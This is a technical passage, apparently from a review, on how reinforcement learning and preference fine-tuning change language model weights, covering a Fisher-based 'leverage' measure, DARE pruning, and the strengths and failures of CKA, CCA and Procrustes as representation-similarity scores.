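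Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report in detail, the average overlap between runs ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across weight matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for independent masks. This excess is moderate. If each run changes 60% of the weights, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The shared positions formed stripes along particular rows and columns. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

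Mukherjee and colleagues reported a one-sided overlap, the share of one run's changed weights that another run also changed.

| What differed between the runs | Observed overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

Each row has two observed values because the overlap depends on which run is the starting point.

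Independent masks are a weak baseline here. All the runs start from the same weights, and small weights change more easily than large ones because of rounding, so two runs would tend to change the same small weights even if their gradients were unrelated. A stricter baseline would shuffle the changed positions only among weights of similar size.

### Does RLVR avoid the leading directions?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the shared positions reflect a bias toward certain parts of the pretrained model. To test this, they rebuilt each weight matrix from its k leading singular components and labeled the largest entries of the result principal weights. RLVR changed fewer principal weights, and more small-valued weights, than expected by chance. The overlap between principal weights and changed positions fell further when they excluded principal weights that were also small.

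They explain the pattern in three steps, which they call the Three-Gate Theory:

1. Each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's output probabilities only slightly. If the change, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is at most K, the size of the weight update is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the least sensitivity of the outputs to any weight change the update could make.
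2. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the update away from the leading directions, where a small change would have a large effect, and toward less sensitive ones.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the preference looks like sparsity.

The argument depends most on the second step, which has the weakest support. The theorems behind it show that a small update in any direction leaves the singular values and leading subspaces nearly intact. Zhu and colleagues used the principal weights as a proxy for sensitivity because measuring it directly would take too much compute. Those weights tend to be large, so rounding alone would produce much of the apparent avoidance.

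Their most inventive experiment changes the weights without changing the function. In an attention layer, each head computes value vectors V and passes a mixture of them through output weights W_O. Zhu and colleagues multiplied both by a rotation R, so that the two rotations cancel:

(VR)(W_O R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ W_Oᵀ = V W_Oᵀ.

In one experiment, researchers altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and also reordered the heads in one of them. They then ran RLVR and compared the weight positions it changed with those it changed in an unmodified copy. The overlap dropped to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

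The experiment rules out the idea that RLVR preferentially updates fixed positions in the weight matrices regardless of the values there. Zhu and colleagues take it as strong evidence that pretrained geometry steers the updates. But the rotation preserves each matrix's singular values and only carries its singular vectors into new coordinates, as in the rotated network in the first section, while scrambling the individual entries, including which ones are small. The result is therefore equally consistent with their theory and with an explanation based on rounding or on Adam's rescaling of each entry's gradient.

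Adapters allow a more direct test because researchers can choose their starting directions. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA, which starts an adapter in the leading singular directions of the weights, gave RLVR no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates, as their theory predicts. MiLoRA starts in the weakest directions, so it should do well under the same theory. In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared PiSSA and MiLoRA with new versions that use the same singular directions but start with unit-length vectors and no initial update.

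| Adapter | Starting directions | Scaled by singular values | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random | No | 62.4% |
| PiSSA | Leading | Yes | 4.6% |
| MiLoRA | Weakest | Yes | 51.7% |
| LoRA-RLPO | Leading | No | 65.0% |
| LoRA-RLMO | Weakest | No | 63.8% |

Without the scaling, the leading directions gave the best average, and the adapter stayed closely aligned with them throughout training. The collapse seems to have happened mainly because the scaling enlarges the early steps. The leading directions still appear more fragile than the weakest ones. Another method, OLoRA, uses the leading directions without scaling and still lost some reward late in training, while its counterpart for the weakest directions remained almost as stable as LoRA.

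Adapters that follow the preference described by Zhu and colleagues also work. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built rank-16 adapters from the small and non-principal entries of the weights. On Qwen3-8B, the adapters scored 23.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 78.0% on the easier MATH-500, compared with 23.3% and 78.4% for full training. RLVR can evidently succeed in more than one part of the weight space, so learning the new ability doesn't necessarily require changing the weights where full training changes them.

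### Shared positions, different directions

Runs that change the same weights may still change them in different directions. Wu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity, layer by layer, between the weight deltas of pairs of RLVR models trained from the same base. Cosine similarity is 1 when two deltas point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it was close to 0 in nearly every layer.

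The two findings are compatible because a mask ignores the sign and size of each change. Suppose two runs change six weights as follows:

- Run 1: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- Run 2: (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0)

The masks are identical, so the Jaccard overlap is 1, but the cosine similarity is 0. Conversely, the deltas (10, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1, 1) share only one of five changed positions, for an overlap of 0.2, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. A stable set of changed positions could reflect which weights move easily, while the direction depends on the data and the randomly sampled answers.

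Wu and colleagues infer that independent RLVR runs strengthen different circuits for the same task. They support this by noting that averaging two RLVR models lowered their accuracy on grade-school mathematics, whereas averaging two SFT models raised it. But perpendicular deltas are weak evidence of different circuits. If each delta consisted of a shared part and an unrelated part three times as long, the cosine similarity would be only 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, even if the shared part produced all of the improvement. This is plausible because Cai and colleagues kept nearly all the accuracy with only a single rank-one component.

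Some ways of merging do work. Zhu, Cong and colleagues combined RLVR models with different specialties by merging the changes in their singular vectors while holding the original singular values fixed. The merged model recovered the specialists' abilities without further training. A researcher would have to compare the circuits themselves to find out whether two runs strengthened the same one.

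## How strongly outputs respond to a weight change

Two updates of the same size can change a model's outputs by very different amounts. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles, once with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, and once with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies tries random changes to all the weights and moves toward those that score well. The two models solved 74.5% and 75.1% of the puzzles. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO but changed the output probabilities on the puzzles slightly less.

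To compare training stages fairly, researchers need to know how much a network's outputs change per unit of weight change. Shiromani measures this with a ratio called leverage.

### From weights to output probabilities

Suppose a model gives token a the probability pₐ before an update and qₐ after it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

KL = Σ qₐ log(qₐ / pₐ).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

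Let Δ be the weight delta, and suppose the model moves only a small fraction α of the way along it. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. The logit of token a changes by about αuₐ, where uₐ is the rate at which it changes along Δ. The new probabilities are then

qₐ = pₐ exp(αuₐ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p exp(αu) over all tokens. Substituting this into the KL formula gives

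KL = α × (mean of u under q) − log Z.

If m and v are the mean and variance of u under the old probabilities, then to second order the mean under q is m + αv, and log Z is αm + α²v/2. The terms in m cancel, leaving

KL ≈ α²v / 2.

The variance appears because only differences between logits matter. If two tokens are equally likely and the update raises only the first one's logit, at a rate of 1, then v = 0.25. For α = 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.00125 nats. If the first token already had a probability of 99%, v would be 0.0099 and the KL divergence about 25 times smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "She drank a cup of", an update that favors liquids in general might raise the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally and hardly change the choice between them.

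Each uₐ is a weighted sum of the entries of Δ, so v is a quadratic function of Δ. Averaging over every token position in a text gives

KL ≈ ½ α² ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ measures how sensitive the outputs are to weight i alone, and its off-diagonal entries describe how changes to two weights combine. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use the same formula to choose training examples that leave a model's other behavior alone.

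Outputs can respond much more strongly to weight changes in some directions than in others. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) studied the curvature of the loss, which is closely related to this sensitivity, and found that in a recurrent network with 4,611 weights it was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 directions.

### Removing the effect of size

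A larger update usually has a larger effect, so Shiromani divides by the squared relative displacement r²:

c(Δ) = ½ ΔᵀFΔ / r².

Doubling Δ multiplies both the numerator and r² by four, so c depends only on the direction of the update. Leverage compares this with the average for random changes at the same starting checkpoint:

leverage = c(Δ) / c(random).

An update with a leverage of 100 changes the outputs, measured by KL divergence, 100 times as much as a random weight change of the same size.

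For the small network from the first section, let y be the logit for "yes", let the logit for "no" be 0, and average over inputs A and B. The rotation has a leverage of 0.0006, compared with 1.2 for the single edit, even though the rotation's displacement is much larger. The rotation's leverage isn't exactly zero because the formula follows a straight line between the two sets of weights, and networks partway along that line do give different outputs. The edit reversed the answer for A with a leverage close to 1, so an update with ordinary leverage can still change the network's answer.

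Shiromani computes the rates uₐ exactly by automatic differentiation, which takes about as long as three ordinary runs of the model. Another method is to change the weights slightly and measure the KL divergence directly, but rounding errors set a floor of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token. Dividing that floor by a very small r² made one update look 72 times as consequential as it was.

### Three kinds of random change

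The choice of random change determines what the comparison can reveal. Shiromani uses three:

- An isotropic change draws a random number for every weight from the same normal distribution. It gives the main leverage figure.
- A profile-matched change is also random, but each weight tensor (a weight matrix or vector) has the same norm as in the real update. This removes any advantage the update gets from changing sensitive tensors more than others.
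- A sign-flipped change keeps the size of every weight's change and randomizes its sign. This also preserves which individual weights changed most, so any remaining leverage must come from how the changes combine.

Suppose two weights each have Fᵢᵢ = 1, their off-diagonal entry is 0.9, and training raises both by 1. Then ΔᵀFΔ = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. If the signs of the two changes were random, the result would be 3.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, averaging 2. The leverage against sign-flipped changes is therefore 3.8 / 2 = 1.9. If the changes to a thousand weights all move the same logit by the same amount in the same direction, the leverage is 1,000.

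The average over sign flips is Σ FᵢᵢΔᵢ², which uses only the diagonal of F. Some methods, including the knowledge-editing method *FisherEdit* (2026), use this sum to approximate the full effect. For the released DPO and RLVR updates below, the approximation would be too low by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

### Leverage of released models

Shiromani measured each stage's update at the checkpoint the stage started from. The evaluation text was about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code. RL-Zero is RLVR run directly on the base model.

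| Stage | Models | Relative displacement | Leverage (isotropic) | Leverage (signs flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining windows | Olmo 3 7B | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| SFT | Olmo 3 7B | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| RL-Zero | Olmo 3 7B | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| RLVR after DPO | Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 | 264–533 |
| DPO | Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, Zephyr 7B | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

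The profile-matched results were close to the isotropic ones, so the choice of tensors explains little of the leverage. Flipping the signs lowered the leverage by at most a factor of four, which means most of the leverage of DPO and RLVR comes from the combined effect of many small changes.

A weight change with high leverage can still have a small total effect. Olmo 3's Think SFT and its RL-Zero run on mathematics started from the same base model, so they share the same random baseline. Leverage times squared displacement is 5.4 × 0.15² = 0.12 for SFT and 710 × 0.00127² = 0.0011 for RL-Zero. By this rough estimate, SFT changed the outputs about 100 times as much, despite its much lower leverage.

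The pretraining result is surprising because a long stretch of training might be expected to move the weights mainly in directions that strongly affect the outputs. Shiromani explains it with a simplified model of late pretraining, in which gradient noise is strongest in those directions but the loss also pulls the weights back most strongly there. Over a long window the two effects balance, and the weights move roughly equally far in every direction.

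Shorter windows support this account. On ordinary prose, 814 steps of Olmo 3 pretraining had a leverage of 4 to 15, while windows of 30,000 steps or more ranged from 0.6 to 1.5. But on mathematics and code, some of the long windows reached 25, which this account doesn't predict. Part of the weight change in those windows was probably steady learning rather than noise.

A weight change with a leverage of 1 can also be useful. *Neural Thickets* (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that some of the changes improved performance on reasoning tasks. These improvements were more common in larger models.

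### How leverage changes during training

SFT's low leverage might be due to its large displacement rather than to the training method. Shiromani tested this with training runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, measuring leverage at regular intervals. All the runs kept a float32 master copy of the weights, because training without one lowered leverage by up to a factor of seven.

| Training | Learning rate | Relative displacement, first to last | Leverage, first to last |
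|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.024% to 0.13% | 267 to 35 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% to 3.7% | 21 to 6.7 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009% to 0.032% | 728 to 509 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.91% to 3.0% | 65 to 25 |
| GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.013% to 0.034% | 283 to 300 |
| GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13% to 0.23% | 256 to 232 |

Leverage fell as SFT and DPO moved the weights further. In the first SFT run it fell roughly as displacement to the power −1.3, so doubling the displacement cut it by a factor of about 2.4. Under GRPO, leverage stayed between about 200 and 320 across all runs, but those runs lasted only 150 steps.

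Much of the gap in leverage between the released stages therefore reflects how far their weights moved. At a displacement of 0.05%, SFT on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a leverage of 804, well within the range of the RL-Zero runs. The released RL-Zero and RLVR updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of that SFT run at matching displacements. The base models also differ, so the remaining gap may not be due to reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 DPO updates were harder to explain, with 3 to 73 times the leverage of Shiromani's own 7B runs.

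### Reproducing a released DPO stage

Shiromani also checked whether released DPO models contain something that ordinary DPO runs lack, using the two repeats of OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage described earlier, which had different data orders. The repeats moved the weights by 0.0859% and 0.0855%, compared with 0.0852% for the released model, and their leverage was 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452. The published recipe is evidently enough to produce the released model's leverage.

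Training the same SFT checkpoint with a plain DPO recipe gave a leverage of 237 to 311, about a fifth of the released model's, at nearly the same displacement. Shiromani then changed one or two parts of the published recipe at a time and compared leverage at a displacement of 0.05%.

| Recipe | Leverage |
|---|---|
| Published recipe | 2,353 |
| Shorter maximum text length | 2,307 |
| Constant learning rate | 2,113 |
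| Different preference data | 1,282 |
| Constant learning rate and batches of 8 instead of 128 | 573 |
| Standard DPO loss | 323 |

The published loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so long answers don't dominate, and multiplies the preference gap by a larger constant. Both features changed together in the last row. In separate runs with smaller batches, length normalization alone raised leverage and the larger constant alone lowered it, so the normalization probably accounts for the result in the last row.

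Large batches helped only with the published loss. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with the standard loss, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 made almost no difference. Leverage therefore depends on the particular training recipe, and two DPO stages can differ more from each other in leverage than either does from an RLVR stage.

### Dropping parts of an update at random

Leverage can also predict how well an update works after part of it is removed. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which resets a random share of the changed weights to their old values and scales up the remaining changes to compensate. For many SFT updates, DARE could remove 90% of the changes with little loss of performance, and up to 99% in the largest models. It failed after further pretraining, which had changed individual weights by as much as 0.03, compared with about 0.002 for SFT.

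Suppose DARE keeps each change with probability p and multiplies it by 1/p. The average change to each weight stays at Δᵢ, but the random error has an average square of

Δᵢ² (1 − p) / p.

The errors in different weights are independent, so the off-diagonal terms of F average out. The expected damage is ½ Σ FᵢᵢΔᵢ² (1 − p) / p, which contains the same sum as the sign-flipped comparison. Dividing by the KL divergence of the whole update gives

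relative damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p × ρₛ),

where ρₛ is the leverage against sign-flipped changes.

For OLMo 2 1B's RLVR update, ρₛ is 474. Keeping 10% of the update should cause relative damage of 0.9 / (0.1 × 474) = 1.9%, and Shiromani measured 2.0%. Keeping only 1% should cause 21%, and the measured damage was 22%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's update, ρₛ is only 18.4, so keeping 10% should cause 49%, and the measured damage was 53%. Across six released updates, the rule was accurate to within about a factor of two whenever it predicted damage below 50%.

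According to the rule, DARE should fail when it keeps only 10% of the changes and the update's ρₛ is below about 6. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' results for SFT. Their SFT updates were probably small enough to have higher leverage, and they measured task performance, which may not drop even when the output probabilities change substantially.

The scaling factor also affects the damage. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, dropped 99% of an update to BERT, an older language model, and scaled the remaining changes by the usual factor of 100. The model's score on a grammar test fell from 56.2 to 4.3. Using a smaller factor raised the score to 49.0. A smaller factor weakens the update on average but reduces the random error.

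### What leverage leaves out

The formula describes small steps from the starting checkpoint and can be badly wrong over long distances. Shiromani followed the straight line from an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia-160M, a small open model, to its final checkpoint. The KL divergence from the start rose to 2.66 nats at 30% of the way, then fell to 0.40 nats at the end. Leverage also depends on where it is measured. For one pretraining update to the larger Pythia-1.4B, it was 3.5 to 5.6 times as high at the end of the update as at the start.

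The result also depends on the evaluation text. Olmo 3's RL-Zero run on mathematics had a leverage of 4,356 on a short set of worked mathematics problems and 235 on Wikipedia text. Within the mixed text, 1% of the token positions accounted for 11% to 44% of the total effect of each released update, so a single average can hide a large change at a few positions.

Leverage doesn't distinguish good output changes from bad ones. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a different ratio, task improvement per unit of output change. When they trained Qwen3-8B on questions and final answers without any reasoning, its outputs moved steadily away from the original model's while its reasoning got worse. Training only selected layers on the same kind of data improved performance on the target task and preserved reasoning.

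Leverage also doesn't show whether a mechanism persisted. A DPO update with a leverage of 5,000 might strengthen a circuit that the SFT model already had, or build a new one that produces the same probabilities. An update that replaced a mechanism without changing the answers, as in the earlier sorting and counting example, could have very low leverage.

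## Comparing activations with CKA, CCA, Procrustes and neighbor measures

Leverage relates a change in the weights to a change in the outputs without measuring the activations in between. To compare activations, researchers run the same texts through both checkpoints and compute a similarity score for each layer. Most of these scores were first used on neural networks between 2017 and 2021, mainly to compare models trained from different random weights. Later tests found that a score can stay high when a network stops working and fall close to zero when its behavior hardly changes.

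### The activation matrices

These measures compare two activation matrices, X from the earlier checkpoint and Y from the later one, with one row per token position. Row i must come from the same token of the same text in both.

The choice of tokens affects what the score measures. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks the activations from every token position except padding (filler that brings texts to equal length), at 11 points in each layer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, uses only the last token of each input. A last-token score reflects the model's state just before it answers, whereas a score over all tokens mostly reflects how the model processes ordinary text.

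Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before comparing the matrices, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the result. In the formulas below, X and Y are centered this way and have n rows.

### Centered kernel alignment

Linear CKA asks whether the two checkpoints agree on which inputs are alike. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. The calculation has three steps:

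1. For each checkpoint, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two n by n matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
2. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products.
3. Divide by the norms of both matrices, so that identical patterns score 1.

The sum in step 2 also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y, so

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

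The form that uses XᵀY takes much less computation and memory for long texts. With 50,000 token positions and 4,096 neurons, XᵀY has 16.8 million entries, while XXᵀ has 2.5 billion.

Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change CKA, because rotation leaves every dot product unchanged and the multiplier cancels in the division. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to such stretching because networks trained from different random weights had developed similar large directions, from which the researchers concluded that the size of a direction carries information.

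### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. The search then repeats, with each new pair uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until there are as many correlations as neurons. With p neurons, the usual score is the mean:

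mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p.

CCA's weights can take any values, so applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the score. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer could undo any such map. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with this property can't distinguish between representations when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 4,000 token positions, for example, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations can match almost any pattern across the positions, so unrelated models can look identical.

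CCA also gives every direction equal weight, however little the activations vary along it. Two variants try to correct this. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by the variance along them), usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the original activations its direction accounts for.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

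The orthogonal Procrustes method rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance:

distance² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Researchers usually scale both matrices to norm 1 first. The normalized similarity is then

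s = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

and the squared distance is 2 − 2s.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams et al., 2021) converts the similarity score s into an angle, arccos(s), which obeys the triangle inequality, unlike standard CKA and CCA scores. This helps when comparing a series of checkpoints. If SFT changes a layer by 10 degrees and RLVR changes it by another 5, the angle between the base model and the final one must be between 5 and 15 degrees.

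The same paper connects Procrustes to CCA. Equalizing the variance of all directions before rotating turns the Procrustes similarity into the mean canonical correlation, and equalizing it partially gives scores between the two.

### Distances and neighbors

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each of two checkpoints, it lists the similarity or distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists. Klabunde and colleagues explain that the original version used Pearson correlation between activation vectors and Spearman's rank correlation between the lists. Pearson correlation depends on each vector's average over neurons, so a rotation can change it, though rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) state in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that RSA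 is equivalent to CKA when it uses distances and one extra centering step.

Neighbor measures compare only each input's nearest neighbors. For each input, the researcher finds the k other inputs with the most similar activations at each checkpoint, computes the share that appears in both lists, and then averages over all inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses k = 5 and calls the result mutual nearest neighbor overlap. If the lists share three of five inputs, the overlap is 0.6. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either list, which gives 3/7, or 0.43.

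| Measure | Rotation | Equal scaling of all directions | Shift of all inputs | Unequal scaling of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
| Mean CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Procrustes (centered and normalized) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
| RSA (ranked Euclidean distances) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
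| Neighbor overlap (cosine similarity) | No effect | No effect | Changes the score | Changes the score |

### One shared direction out of 100

These measures can give nearly opposite scores for the same change. Suppose a layer's activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 100 and the other 99 with a variance of 1 each. Training keeps the high-variance direction and replaces the 99 low-variance ones with unrelated directions of the same variance. With enough inputs, chance correlations are negligible and the scores depend only on the variances.

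Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is a weighted sum over pairs of directions:

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼmᵢⱼ / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²),

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of directions in X and Y, and mᵢⱼ is the squared correlation between them. Only the shared direction contributes to the numerator, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 99 × 1² = 10,099. CKA is therefore 10,000 / 10,099, or 0.99.

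For Procrustes, the only nonzero singular value of the covariance between X and Y is 100. The total variance in each checkpoint is 100 + 99 = 199, so the similarity is 100 / 199, or 0.50. For CCA, one correlation is 1 and the other 99 are 0, so the mean is 0.01. SVCCA wouldn't help, because explaining 99% of the variance takes 99 of the 100 directions.

The scores for the opposite change follow in the same way.

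| What training replaces | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 99 small directions | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| The one large direction | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

CKA weights each shared direction by the square of its variance, Procrustes weights it by the variance, and CCA weights all shared directions equally. The right weighting depends on how later layers use the activations. If later layers multiply a low-variance direction by large weights, replacing that direction could change every answer while barely changing CKA.

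Neighbor overlap would give a result close to CCA's here, because the small differences add up across 99 dimensions and largely determine which inputs are closest. With 1,000 normally distributed inputs and k = 5, replacing the small directions would leave an overlap of only about 2%.

### Very large activations in language models

Some language models have layers where variance is at least as concentrated as in this example. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance. The largest activations in Llama-3-8B and OLMo 2 7B reached only 30 to 40, and models of this kind needed hundreds of components to explain that much. If the large direction in the example had 90% of the variance instead of 50%, CKA would be 0.9999 even with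 every other direction replaced.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two forms of large values. Massive activations are single huge values at very few tokens, while outlier features are neurons with large values at most tokens. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none was in a dimension with massive activations.

A single massive activation can dominate CKA. Suppose 10,000 ordinary tokens each have 1,536 activations of about 1, for a total squared norm of about 15 million, and one more token has an activation of 8,000. Its square is 64 million, about 80% of the combined total. If post-training doesn't change that token's activations, CKA will stay above 0.999 even if the activations of every ordinary token become unrelated to their previous values. High CKA between a base model and its post-trained version may therefore mean only that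 both have the same massive activation.

One remedy is to remove the dominant dimensions before comparing. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation, set these dimensions to zero because it found that they substantially inflated the cosine similarity between languages in Gemma-3-4B and 12B. Zeroing them could also hide a real change in those dimensions, so it is safer to report scores both with and without them.

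### Tests against behavior

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures in 2019 on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for mean CCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. But on transformers, all the measures did better than chance and CKA had no clear advantage.

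This result is a major reason CKA became popular, but it's a weak reason to use CKA on successive checkpoints, whose layers already correspond. Networks with high CKA also shared only part of their activations. In the layer before the output, they shared about ten dimensions, one for each image class.

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested whether the scores follow changes in what a network can do. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, and trained a probe to predict a sentence's sentiment from what remained. With the full layer, the probe's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the score showed a bigger difference than it did between two BERT models with different random seeds.

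| Measure | Components removed before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's above-chance accuracy. PWCCA detected the damage earliest, but it failed a different test because it rated layer 7 in one BERT model as further from layer 7 in another with a different seed than from any other layer in the same model.

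The same paper then compared the scores with differences in accuracy across many models. The researchers took the most accurate model as a reference, measured every other model's distance from it, and computed the rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy. The correlation would be 1 if both measures ranked the models in the same order.

| What varied between models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
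|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and removed components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

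The fine-tuning row is closest to a comparison of training stages, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT. Their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, but the scores tracked these large differences only moderately. However, the activations came from ordinary sentences, so the scores could partly predict failures on data they hadn't covered. On the antonym and number tests, where accuracy varied less, no measure predicted accuracy well.

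In tests by Ding and colleagues, Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, and they recommend it as a starting point for developing better ones. The models they tested are older and much smaller than current ones, and a probe's accuracy shows what information a layer contains, not whether the model uses it. *ReSi* (2024) is a later benchmark for similarity measures that also addresses how to establish when two representations are similar.

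### Changing CKA while keeping the behavior

CKA can also report a large change when almost nothing has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some inputs' activations move ever further in one direction while the rest stay put. CKA between the old and new activations approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √d,

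where ρ is the share of inputs that stay put, m is their mean activation and d is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². The next layer can ignore the whole movement if its weights are perpendicular to that direction.

The result also applies when a single input moves, because after centering, moving one input is the same as moving all the others the opposite way. Here ρ is 1/n and m is the moving input's activation. In the 100-direction example, d = 199² / 10,099 = 3.9. With 10,000 inputs, if the moving input's activation started at average length, CKA would fall toward 1/9,999 × √3.9, or 0.0002, even though the other 9,999 hadn't moved relative to one another.

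Davari and colleagues confirmed this on an image classifier. They moved the activations of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes, and CKA fell quickly to almost zero. The same linear classifier still classified both the old and the new activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image out of tens of thousands could also lower CKA drastically, but only if they moved very far.

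They then trained a classifier to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its original outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they maximized CKA between all layers and 85.4% after they minimized it. They could also make the chart of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin. In the network with maximized CKA, training had pushed the activations for a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

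Later work repeated this on other kinds of network. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* moved a vision transformer's weights along a path that hardly affected its outputs, chosen to lower CKA with the original network. CKA fell below the level for an untrained network, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98. Even when random changes reduced accuracy to chance, CKA stayed well above its value for the still-accurate network at the end of the chosen path.

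*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have low CKA with one another. The models still produced very similar outputs, and the gradients of their next-token loss were also similar. Noise can also lower CKA without such training. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise in irrelevant directions reduces CKA to the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the original activations and n is the number of inputs. With 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.05.

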